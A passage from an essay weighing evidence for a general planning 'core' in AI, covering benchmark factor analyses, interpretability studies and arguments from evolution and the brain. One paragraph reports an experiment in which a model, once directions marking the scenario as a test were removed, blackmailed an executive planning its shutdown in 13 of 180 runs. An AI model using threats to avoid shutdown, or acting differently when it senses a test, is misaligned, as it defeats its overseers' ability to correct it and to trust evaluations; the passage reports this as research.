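The overlap varies by chance but is nearly always between 20 and 30 elements, so most correlations fall between 0.4 and 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component explains about 55% of the variance. If each test draws on 75 elements instead of 50, the average correlation is 0.75 and the first component explains about 78%, similar to the figures for language models.

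None of the 100 elements is a general ability, and nothing coordinates them. The general factor roughly summarises a person's total strength across all the elements, but it does not correspond to any one part of the mind. Krakauer likewise distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical regularity from general intelligence as a cause.

In a language model, the elements could be the small units of knowledge and skill that Michaud and colleagues called quanta. A mathematics test and a programming test might both require the model to follow a long question, keep track of variables and do arithmetic. A model with more of these skills would do better on both tests, whether or not it had a planner.

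### Why models are an unusual sample

Scores on different tasks can correlate even if a separate system performs each task. Suppose that each of 20 companies trains one network to play chess and another to translate. Richer companies can afford more computation and better engineers for both, so companies with a good chess network will tend to have a good translator. An analyst with one pair of scores per company would find a strong general factor, although no network did both jobs. The factor would reflect the companies' budgets and the generality of their learning methods, not the general competence of any trained system.

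Budgets affect language models in the same way, and later models have usually had larger ones. Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each test. After he subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns controlled for the number of weights instead, and the average correlation between his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the general factor remains after each correction. But neither correction fully removes the effect of budgets, because models from the same month can have very different budgets, and models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training.

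These corrections may also remove too much. If steering cores exist, larger networks with more training probably have better ones, so subtracting the effect of size would also subtract part of the core's effect. Kearns describes the dominant factor as a proxy for size, but size might improve scores by improving a core. He acknowledges that his model cannot identify causes.

Models also learn from much the same text as each other. If the web has a lot of good material on both law and medicine, a developer that collects more web text or filters it better will produce a model that is better at both. People's experiences overlap too, but much less than the text used to train different models.

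Many of the models are also closely related. Anyone can download a model, adjust it slightly and publish the result under another name, and treating these versions as independent makes findings look more certain than they are. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and reduced them to 591, mainly by removing those with nearly identical scores or similar names. They got very similar results from larger samples, so near-copies did not create the general factor. But two models with different names can still come from the same original, so the sample contains fewer than 591 independent cases.

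Factor analysis can also miss a shared mechanism, because it studies only differences between models. If every model had an equally good steering core, all the variance in scores would come from knowledge and other skills. The strength of a general factor therefore cannot establish whether there is a core.

### Uneven abilities and the case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can measure intelligence. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Nobody has a principled way to list all the goals and environments or to decide how much each should count, and equally reasonable sets of weights may produce very different rankings. A single number also discards much information where abilities correlate weakly.

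They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. Doing well on a test doesn't show that a model has general intelligence either. In people, skill at IQ test puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities, but a model could do well on the puzzles without having those other abilities.

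The factor analyses weaken one part of this argument. When tests correlate strongly, the choice of weights hardly matters. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.73, the average Ilić and Gignac found, then two indices each built from a separate set of five tests will have a correlation of 0.93 and will rank models in nearly the same order.

But this holds only for comparisons among language models, on the kinds of tests researchers give them. Weights matter much more when comparing a model with a person. Suppose a model scores 95 on legal questions and 20 on making sense of a cluttered room, while a person scores 60 and 95. The model wins 80 to 67 if legal questions count for 80% of the total, but the person wins 77.5 to 57.5 if the two tests count equally.

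Even an agreed ranking does not provide a unit of measurement. Lewis (*General capability*, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals like those of a temperature scale, so nobody can say whether one improvement was larger than another. This also matters for factor analysis, because in Kearns's results a single factor dominated on one reasonable scale but not on the other.

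A strong general factor is also compatible with very uneven abilities. Imagine three models that score 90, 92 and 94 on law, and 10, 12 and 14 on reading a clock face. The correlation is perfect and one dimension explains all the variance, yet every model is far better at law than at reading clocks. Factor analysis does not measure this gap because it rescales the tests, which removes the difference between their averages. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel could be right about how strange AI systems are compared with people, even if nearly all the differences between AI systems lie along one dimension.

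Real models have had gaps of this kind. In March 2026, no frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although earlier models had reached gold-medal level at olympiad programming. That gap had shrunk greatly by September, so an uneven profile may be only one stage in these systems' development.

Performance is also uneven across tests that look alike. For example, Claude Opus 5's lead over its predecessor was far smaller on the Witness puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Dhar and colleagues found that the models that did best on earlier versions of ARC were not always the ones users preferred on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers.

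### A common core with uneven knowledge

Defenders of a steering core can reply that even a perfect planner fails if it lacks the relevant facts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task only if it has the necessary knowledge and chooses the right actions. Its planner chooses correctly 90% of the time in every domain, but the model has the necessary knowledge for 95% of programming tasks and only 30% of tasks in an unfamiliar game. It will succeed at about 86% of the programming tasks and 27% of the game tasks, so its scores will be very uneven even though it uses the same planner for both.

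Ilić and Gignac's results have roughly this form, with a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. But their general factor is a poor candidate for steering. None of the 12 tests required a model to pursue an outcome over a series of actions, and the test most closely related to the factor was a set of multiple-choice questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics. The factor might instead represent reading comprehension, mathematical skill or the quality of the training data.

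The reply also risks being untestable, because a defender can attribute any failure to missing knowledge. Researchers could test it by supplying that knowledge, as in the experiment suggested for small agents, and comparing unrelated models with similar budgets and release dates. If scores on planning tasks from distant domains were still correlated, that would favour a steering core; otherwise, the results would favour specialised competences, unless all the models had equally good cores. None of the factor analyses described here used such a set of tasks.

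As a related experiment, Epoch proposes finding an unusual test that models have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. It is hard to decide what counts as unusual, since outsiders do not know what a model saw in training. Epoch also suspects a selection effect, because tests on which the leading models do badly attract more attention. Researchers looking for unusual tests may therefore end up with a set that makes models seem more uneven than they are.

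## What has been found inside trained networks

Test scores alone don't reveal the mechanism that produced them, so some researchers look inside the networks. They study activations, the numbers a network's units compute as it processes an input, and try to find which ones represent a goal or a plan. So far they have found that several networks plan, and that language models use some representations for many purposes, but they haven't found a single planner that works across very different domains.

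### What a steering core would look like

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, describes a mechanism much like a general steering core, which he calls retargetable search. A search is any process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for achieving it. It is retargetable if someone can replace the goal and have the same process plan for the new one. Route-finding software, for example, can find the way to any address on its map. Wentworth thinks people have a far broader version. He mentions a colleague whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates.

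Wentworth wanted to make AI systems safe. If a trained system contains such a search and an internal concept of what its developers want, the developers could connect the two directly. He acknowledged that either assumption might be false, and readers of his post doubted that training would produce a retargetable search at all. One pointed out that a system can't consider every possible plan, so if it compares ten plans and picks the best, most of the skill lies in coming up with those ten.

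Another reader gave the example of Stockfish. Its search would work for any goal on a chessboard, but the knowledge that makes the search fast is specific to winning. If someone asked Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, its scoring of positions and its tables of solved endgames would help little.

Wentworth replied that shortcuts often depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a rough guide to which corridor to try first, wherever the exit is. This is a good answer for goals within one environment, but straight-line distance doesn't help with a task such as moderating a debate. A search could therefore accept many goals in one domain and be useless in every other. A general steering core would need to represent a goal, consider the consequences of possible actions, and do the same for a new goal in a different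 domain.

Researchers look for such mechanisms with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as a future move, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing some activations while the network runs and seeing how the output changes.

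### Look-ahead in a chess network

AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search, so its success did not show that training could produce a search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a program of the same type, without its hand-written search. The network processes each position only once, but it still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

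The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless the player foresees the rook move.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, choosing a change that affected the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version of the network. They then ran the network on the original position while replacing the activations for one square with those from the altered position. The square where the third move ends, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct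 move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to take the probability from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would end, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

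This is strong evidence that gradient descent can produce look-ahead. However, the network's training data was unusual because it came from searches by an earlier version of Leela. The network learned to match a planner's results, partly by planning itself.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles that the network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors, meaning preferences for some moves over others, can override look-ahead.

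Much of the mechanism is specific to chess. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads, out of 360, that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move, which suggests that some components may specialise in sacrifices. The network's input cannot specify any goal other than winning, so studying this network cannot establish whether its look-ahead could be redirected to other goals.

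### Planning in Sokoban and in verse

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a learned planner in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers had not given the agent a world model or a search procedure, or trained it to imitate a planner. Probes could read from its activations which way it would later step onto a square and which way it would push a box. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it. The agent also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, as expected of a planner. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from their destinations.

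Each Sokoban level puts the boxes and destinations in different places, so this planner handles many specific targets. But its plans consist of directions across a grid, which could not represent an offer in a negotiation. The agent never had any kind of task other than Sokoban.

Researchers have also found planning outside board games, in a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the representation of that word or substituted another, the model wrote a different line.

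Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did a similar experiment with the opening line "The soldier marched into the night". The model had planned to end the next line with "fight". When they changed the planned word to "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned word had therefore influenced the word before it.

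This is a small case of steering. The rhyme acts as the goal, the model chooses words that lead up to it, and a new goal produces new choices. This is better evidence of retargeting than the chess study because the researchers changed the goal itself. But neither experiment shows whether the model uses the same mechanism to plan a proof or a computer program, which also require early steps that make sense only because of later ones.

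### Arithmetic and orbits

Other studies have found networks using narrow routines for tasks that a general procedure could solve. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models do simple sums and found a collection of partial rules, each carried out by units that respond to some pattern in the numbers. For 34 + 25, one rule might favour answers between 55 and 65, and another answers ending in 9. Neither rule can do the sum by itself, but 59 is the only answer that satisfies both.

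Such rules resemble the separate skills in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. They are also evidence against the idea that training reliably finds the shortest general solution, since the method children learn for addition is short and works for numbers of any length. But a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has only a fixed number of layers in which to carry digits. A system could also have a general ability to plan while relying on a patchwork of rules for arithmetic, just as a good engineer may have learned the multiplication tables by rote.

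Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It became good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formulas they found looked little like Newton's law of gravitation and differed between samples of solar systems. The model had apparently learned ways to extend a planet's path without relying on the law of gravitation.

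Vafa and colleagues inferred this from the model's answers after fine-tuning, which is less direct than studying activations. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem that general agents contain world models, since the orbit model had only one task and took no actions. It does show that a model can predict very accurately with knowledge too narrow for a planner to use in a new problem.

### A shared workspace in Claude

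The best evidence for a mechanism shared across many domains comes from a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models by Gurnee and colleagues. The study draws its main idea from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which specialised parts of the brain exchange information through a common workspace. The researchers asked whether a language model has anything that plays the role of this workspace.

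They looked for representations that the model could put into words. Let h be the activations at one layer and position in the text, and h_final the activations at the last layer, at that position or a later one. The average effect of a small change in h on h_final is

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

taken over many positions in a thousand passages of text. The model already has a matrix W that converts its final activations into a score for every token. Applying J and then W to the activations at a middle layer gives a list of the words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

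The lens assigns each token a direction in activation space. Typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and the researchers call their combinations the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations.

In one experiment, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

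The J-space has more influence than its size suggests. For another set of 90 questions, the researchers used a separate method to find the model's representation of the unspoken step, then divided it into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the large part did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the J-space from changing.

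They then tested whether different operations use the same representation. When they replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", a model asked for the country's capital, language or continent gave the right answer for China in all three cases. They tried such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, using four operations for each. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

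Many routine computations do not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered French when asked to name the language, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had another representation of the language that the swap did not change.

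Finally, they removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on a range of tasks:

| Little or no effect | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | General-knowledge questions without options |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising |
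| Judging sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Questions with an unspoken intermediate step |

In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that without the J-space, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" but could still recall simple facts. The table suggests another reading, that removing the J-space might interfere with producing words more than with reasoning, since the lens picks out directions that lead to words. In most of the left-column tasks, the model chooses an option or copies text, while the right-column tasks require it to produce its own answer. General-knowledge questions appear in both columns, depending on whether the model gets a list of options.

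Mathematics is a partial exception. The model coped much better with school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though this meant producing more text. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' explanation that the J-space holds intermediate results and that the model needs it less when those results are written down.

### Shared memory and shared steering

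Removing the J-space made language models worse at translation, analogies and ciphers, contrary to the specialised-competences hypothesis, so the models clearly use some of the same important machinery for different tasks. But none of those tasks requires a long series of actions toward an outcome. The shared machinery could be a form of short-term memory.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes the discovery as a "working memory" for intermediate variables. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He also points out that the lens finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

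Under his distinction, a network can have the workspace and still be a collection of narrow routines. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. Each number might come from a set of partial rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found. The routines that supply a country's capital and its language might also be separate, even though both use "France" from the same place. The workspace makes information available to a planner, as Beth's map of the town does, but it is not itself a planner.

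In the same collection, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a language model may consist of many circuits of varying sophistication. They doubt the J-space would integrate and coordinate these circuits as the workspace does in the theory. But they think a model might use the J-space to weigh options against its goals, and they regard the results as some evidence for relatively advanced agency.

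In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on choices, the model had chosen option A, learned that the outcome made it "happy" or "sad", and had to choose again. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space, and swapping them reversed the choice in both directions, so the represented strategy determined the action. But the prompt had named both strategies, so the model did not have to work out a plan.

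Another experiment used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant discovers an executive's affair and learns that he intends to shut it down. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, its J-space contained words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for words that marked the scenario as a test. Strategic assessments therefore appear in the same format as facts about spiders, and at least some of the J-space's contents affect which action the model takes. The experiment does not show what mechanism turns those assessments into a decision, or whether that mechanism also operates when the model plans a program.

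To test for shared steering, researchers would have to change a goal. They could identify the activations that represent the goal in a programming task, replace them with those for a goal in a negotiation, and see whether the same later parts of the network then plan for the new goal. They would also need to disable those parts and check that planning gets worse in both domains while the model's knowledge of each stays intact. Otherwise, the damage might only show that both tasks need working memory.

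### Why a search can miss the mechanism

Most of these findings come from situations that researchers selected because they expected to find something. Jenner and colleagues kept fewer than 3% of their original puzzles and looked for the best line of play only where the network had found it. The experiment with Spanish and French used eight passages. Samples like these can show that a mechanism exists, but they are a poor guide to how often a network uses it.

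They are even less able to show that a network has no steering core. Suppose a model used one in only 1% of its responses. A random sample of 50 responses would include no use of it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and researchers would need around 300 responses for a 95% chance of including one. They would also have to recognise it. *Searching for Search*, an essay on finding search in neural networks, argues that there are many more possible search algorithms than the familiar examples suggest, and that we have little idea which ones networks learn. Jenner and colleagues could test for look-ahead because it is clear what considering the next move means in chess, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be inside a language model drafting a contract.

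The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it produces a list of words without showing how they are related. A list containing "offer", "refuse" and "lower" could reflect a plan to refuse a lower offer or to lower an offer after a refusal. When a swap fails, as most did in the test with 192 trials, the model may have used a separate routine for that task, or the lens may have captured the concept poorly. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct for numbers.

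## Evidence from evolution and the brain

Nobody can yet tell by examining a language model's internals whether it has a general steering core, so researchers often argue from the best-known versatile system, the human mind. Natural selection, a lifetime of learning, and the culture that earlier generations built up together produce a capable adult. The implications for AI depend largely on which of these processes AI training resembles.

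### One versatile species among many specialists

Natural selection is a very general search procedure. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and useful changes accumulate. It produced wings, venom and brains, but like other general methods, it has mostly produced specialists. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers are born with an instinct for building dams, while humans build both dams and spacecraft without an instinct for either. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can look at a hive and a dam and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

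People who expect a steering core emphasise that human abilities reach far beyond the conditions that shaped them, as Yudkowsky and Soares did when they compared humans with falcons and whales. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, quotes Yudkowsky's suggested explanation in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). In Yudkowsky's view, questions about what the world is like, how to find out, and which actions would produce a given result have roughly one kind of answer, so even a simple process of trial and correction pushes learners toward it.

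The same record can support the opposite view, since nearly all species have survived with specialised skills and broad competence may help only in unusual conditions. People's abilities are uneven too, as LeCun stresses, and they learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus. But the number of specialist species is weak evidence about language models. A bee faces a narrow range of problems, much like a network trained on one game, and even someone who believes in steering cores wouldn't expect one to develop under those conditions.

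There is also a selection effect. Only a versatile species can ask how versatile species arise, so anyone who asks will find that evolution produced one on their planet. This would be true whether it happens on one planet in ten or one in a billion, so they can't infer how common it is from that fact alone.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), against the argument that engineers should soon be able to match what blind evolution achieved. They looked for evidence that the selection effect distorts less, including similar abilities that evolved independently in distant lineages. For example, crows and octopuses can solve some unfamiliar problems, and humans could have existed to ask the question even if those animals had never evolved this ability. This makes flexible problem-solving look less like a fluke, though neither animal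 comes close to the breadth of human abilities.

### Evolution and the learner

A genome specifies a brain that can learn, along with innate drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, but each person has to learn Spanish or chess from experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights in which a network stores its knowledge of Spanish and chess. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this difference makes evolution a poor guide to AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted event in which an AI system's abilities suddenly broaden and its good behaviour fails to keep up.

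Byrnes had proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a person.) He used a program that plays Pac-Man:

| Human | Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the program |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

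Evolution doesn't appear in the table because engineers fill its role by writing the code, and Byrnes expected them to keep doing so. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, which makes it hard to test millions of them, but they work by a few simple principles that people can discover without automated search.

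If training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, human evolution is evidence that a search can produce a general learner. It is not direct evidence that training leaves a general steering core in a network's weights, as premise 3 of the argument for a core requires. Direct evidence would have to come from what people acquire by learning, and years of playing chess do not obviously make someone a better negotiator.

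One reply is that the table fits language models less well than it fits the Pac-Man program. Language models can learn in context, so gradient descent has produced a learner, as evolution did. Evolution is therefore still a relevant example of what a search can find, even if it is a poor guide to when or how suddenly AI training will find it.

But a genome can store far less than a large neural network. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 450 times as much. A genome has no room for a separate routine for everything an adult might need to do, so selection strongly favoured a compact way of learning. A large network has room for many more routines, so the human case may exaggerate how strongly training favours a shared mechanism.

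### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he credits it with vision, language, movement and the invention of new sciences.

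Byrnes also has an argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome, and it had little time to change after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Yet this one design, unchanged, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes's core is a learning method that keeps changing what the brain knows, whereas a general steering core would be part of the trained system. He illustrates the difference with industrial design. Economists expect people to do research and development before AI can work in a new field, and many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do it. Byrnes thinks this work will be unnecessary because a future AI system will learn the field for itself, as a person does. A person learning to control an unfamiliar robot remotely, for example, will improve within hours without needing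 a new kind of brain.

There is good evidence that the cortex is adaptable. For example, parts of the visual cortex respond to Braille reading in people who have been blind since early childhood. But the cortex is not completely uniform. The fourth layer is thick in the primary visual cortex and barely present in the motor cortex, so evolution has adjusted the design for different jobs. The cortex's uniformity also can't explain what language models lack, because transformers are highly uniform too. Developers use much the same architecture for text, images and sound.

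Critics also ask why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm if it exists. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs are rarely overlooked for long in technologies with such large potential profits, but he cites wheels on suitcases and the mathematics of causal inference as ideas that seem simple only in hindsight. He acknowledges that nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories about its layers disagree. This leaves room for an undiscovered principle, but nobody can yet verify that any such principle is simple.

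His forecasts are bolder than this evidence supports. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would need about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than 30 person-years of research. He also says he believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but he does not defend that belief in the essay.

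### How recent models changed his view

In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes no longer said that language models would "plateau", because that suggests they will stop improving at everything. He now expected them to remain weaker than people in some ways even as they improve, just as chess programs have kept getting better at chess without becoming able to do much else.

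He admitted that the models' current abilities exceeded what he would have guessed earlier. He accepted that they could write almost all the software people want day to day and solve nearly any new olympiad mathematics problem. He attributed this to a huge supply of similar examples and to the billions of dollars he believed companies spend each year on specialised data and training environments.

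A model might invent a mathematical concept, but Byrnes still doubted that it could spend months developing the concept and then build others on top of it if all the new knowledge had to stay in its input. People continually store what they learn, even in everyday work such as packing groceries, where they get a feel for what goes where after enough bags.

Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity invented language, science and a world economy under comparable conditions, and he doubted that the models would do anything similar.

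Shapira objected that similarity to training data no longer explained much, because new proofs and programs all consist of familiar parts. He also thought that software could make up for the lack of continual learning by keeping notes on a model's work and starting another training run every few days. Byrnes thought that open-ended learning would require a different paradigm, and that if someone did achieve it with language models, the result would be more ruthless and alien than the models people know.

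That answer makes his position hard to test. If a language model with regular updates began to accumulate knowledge as people do, Byrnes could call it the new paradigm rather than evidence against him. His narrower claim, that models struggle more as tasks become less familiar, is easier to check. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 later that year is evidence against a strong version of that claim. But those games are short, and Astra did better when it could keep its reasoning between moves, which fits Byrnes's view that how a model stores new knowledge matters.

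Byrnes also thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating what people did in similar situations, while people get theirs mainly from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. If he is right, steering is built into human learning, and pretraining on text has no equivalent. But the difference seems to be one of degree, because developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning, and researchers have found some planning inside a language model.

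### General ability and specialised modules

Psychologists have found both general and specialised abilities in people. The correlations between people's scores on different mental tests suggest a general ability, but Thomson showed that they can arise without a single mechanism.

Brain studies provide more direct evidence. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, describes a "multiple-demand" system in the frontal and parietal cortex that becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2013) examined each participant's brain activity separately, because averaging across people can make neighbouring regions appear to overlap. The same small areas responded to arithmetic, holding information in memory and suppressing irrelevant information.

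*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex* (Woolgar et al., 2010) reports on 80 patients with localised brain injuries. Damage within the multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage elsewhere did not.

Duncan proposes that the system divides a complex task into steps and assembles a mental program to carry them out. The system is the closest known biological counterpart to a general steering core. However, its areas might supply attention or working memory to planning that happens elsewhere, as Claude's J-space might. They also lie next to regions with narrow functions, and they need those regions to write a sentence or recognise a face.

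Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind consists largely of specialised modules. They say a purely general learner could not have solved our ancestors' problems, because success means something different in choosing food, finding a mate and avoiding predators, and because a learner without built-in knowledge would have too many possibilities to consider.

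Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check an "if–then" rule. In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Primer* (1997), they report that fewer than 25% usually choose correctly, but that 65 to 80% do when the task is to catch someone who takes a benefit without meeting its conditions. They infer that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. In *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995), Sperber, Cara and Girotto propose instead that some wordings make the right cards seem more relevant, whatever the subject.

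The argument for modules applies only partly to AI, because developers supply a measure of success for each task and a language model can learn from far more examples than any animal sees. But if conflicting standards of success favour separate mechanisms in animals, they could also favour them in a network with enough capacity.

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence from other species and found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. They cautioned, however, that a general factor in test scores needs independent confirmation, especially in primates. They also distinguished primary modules, which develop automatically with fixed content, from secondary modules, which an animal acquires by practising a learned skill until it becomes automatic. They argued that the minds of humans and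 other vertebrates contain both.

Secondary modules are a useful comparison for AI because they show that a general learner can develop specialised competences. An experienced driver, for example, once had to think about every gear change but now changes gear automatically. A trained network might similarly contain many automatic skills, whether or not it also has something like Duncan's system for combining them.

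### Culture as an explanation of human breadth

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of human success to culture. He describes European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate plenty of a plant called nardoo but grew weaker, because they had not fully prepared it the way Aboriginal people did. Their general intelligence did not make up for lacking knowledge that Aboriginal people had accumulated over generations.

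Henrich also cites a comparison of toddlers with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did no better overall than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others. Adults might therefore owe much of their advantage over other apes to what they learn from other people.

Pope explains the sudden growth of human abilities in the same way. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns disappears when it dies. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if culture preserves only 1/10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He concludes that human breadth came from better and broader "training data", and that we should not expect sudden jumps in AI generality without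 a similar expansion of data.

But other animals also learn from their parents and peers, as young songbirds do. If passing on knowledge is so valuable, the cultural explanation must account for why only one species advanced so quickly. Byrnes suggests, as part of the answer, that early humans had little reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing. Language or some other early invention may also have been essential. Nobody knows enough about the transition to say how gradual a similar change in AI would be.

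Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a loose analogy for AI training, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he argues that Pope's account is incomplete. He says progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without receiving any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and that judgment improves with practice. In January 2025, Byrnes thought public AI models could not, to any significant degree, both select good ideas and accumulate them in a lasting way.

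Culture therefore explains much of what one person can do, but it doesn't explain how people created that culture. A child and a language model can both become versatile without a powerful steering core, by learning from a large store of existing knowledge. Inventing the first boat or the first proof is a harder test of steering, because nobody has written down how to do it.

### What one species can establish

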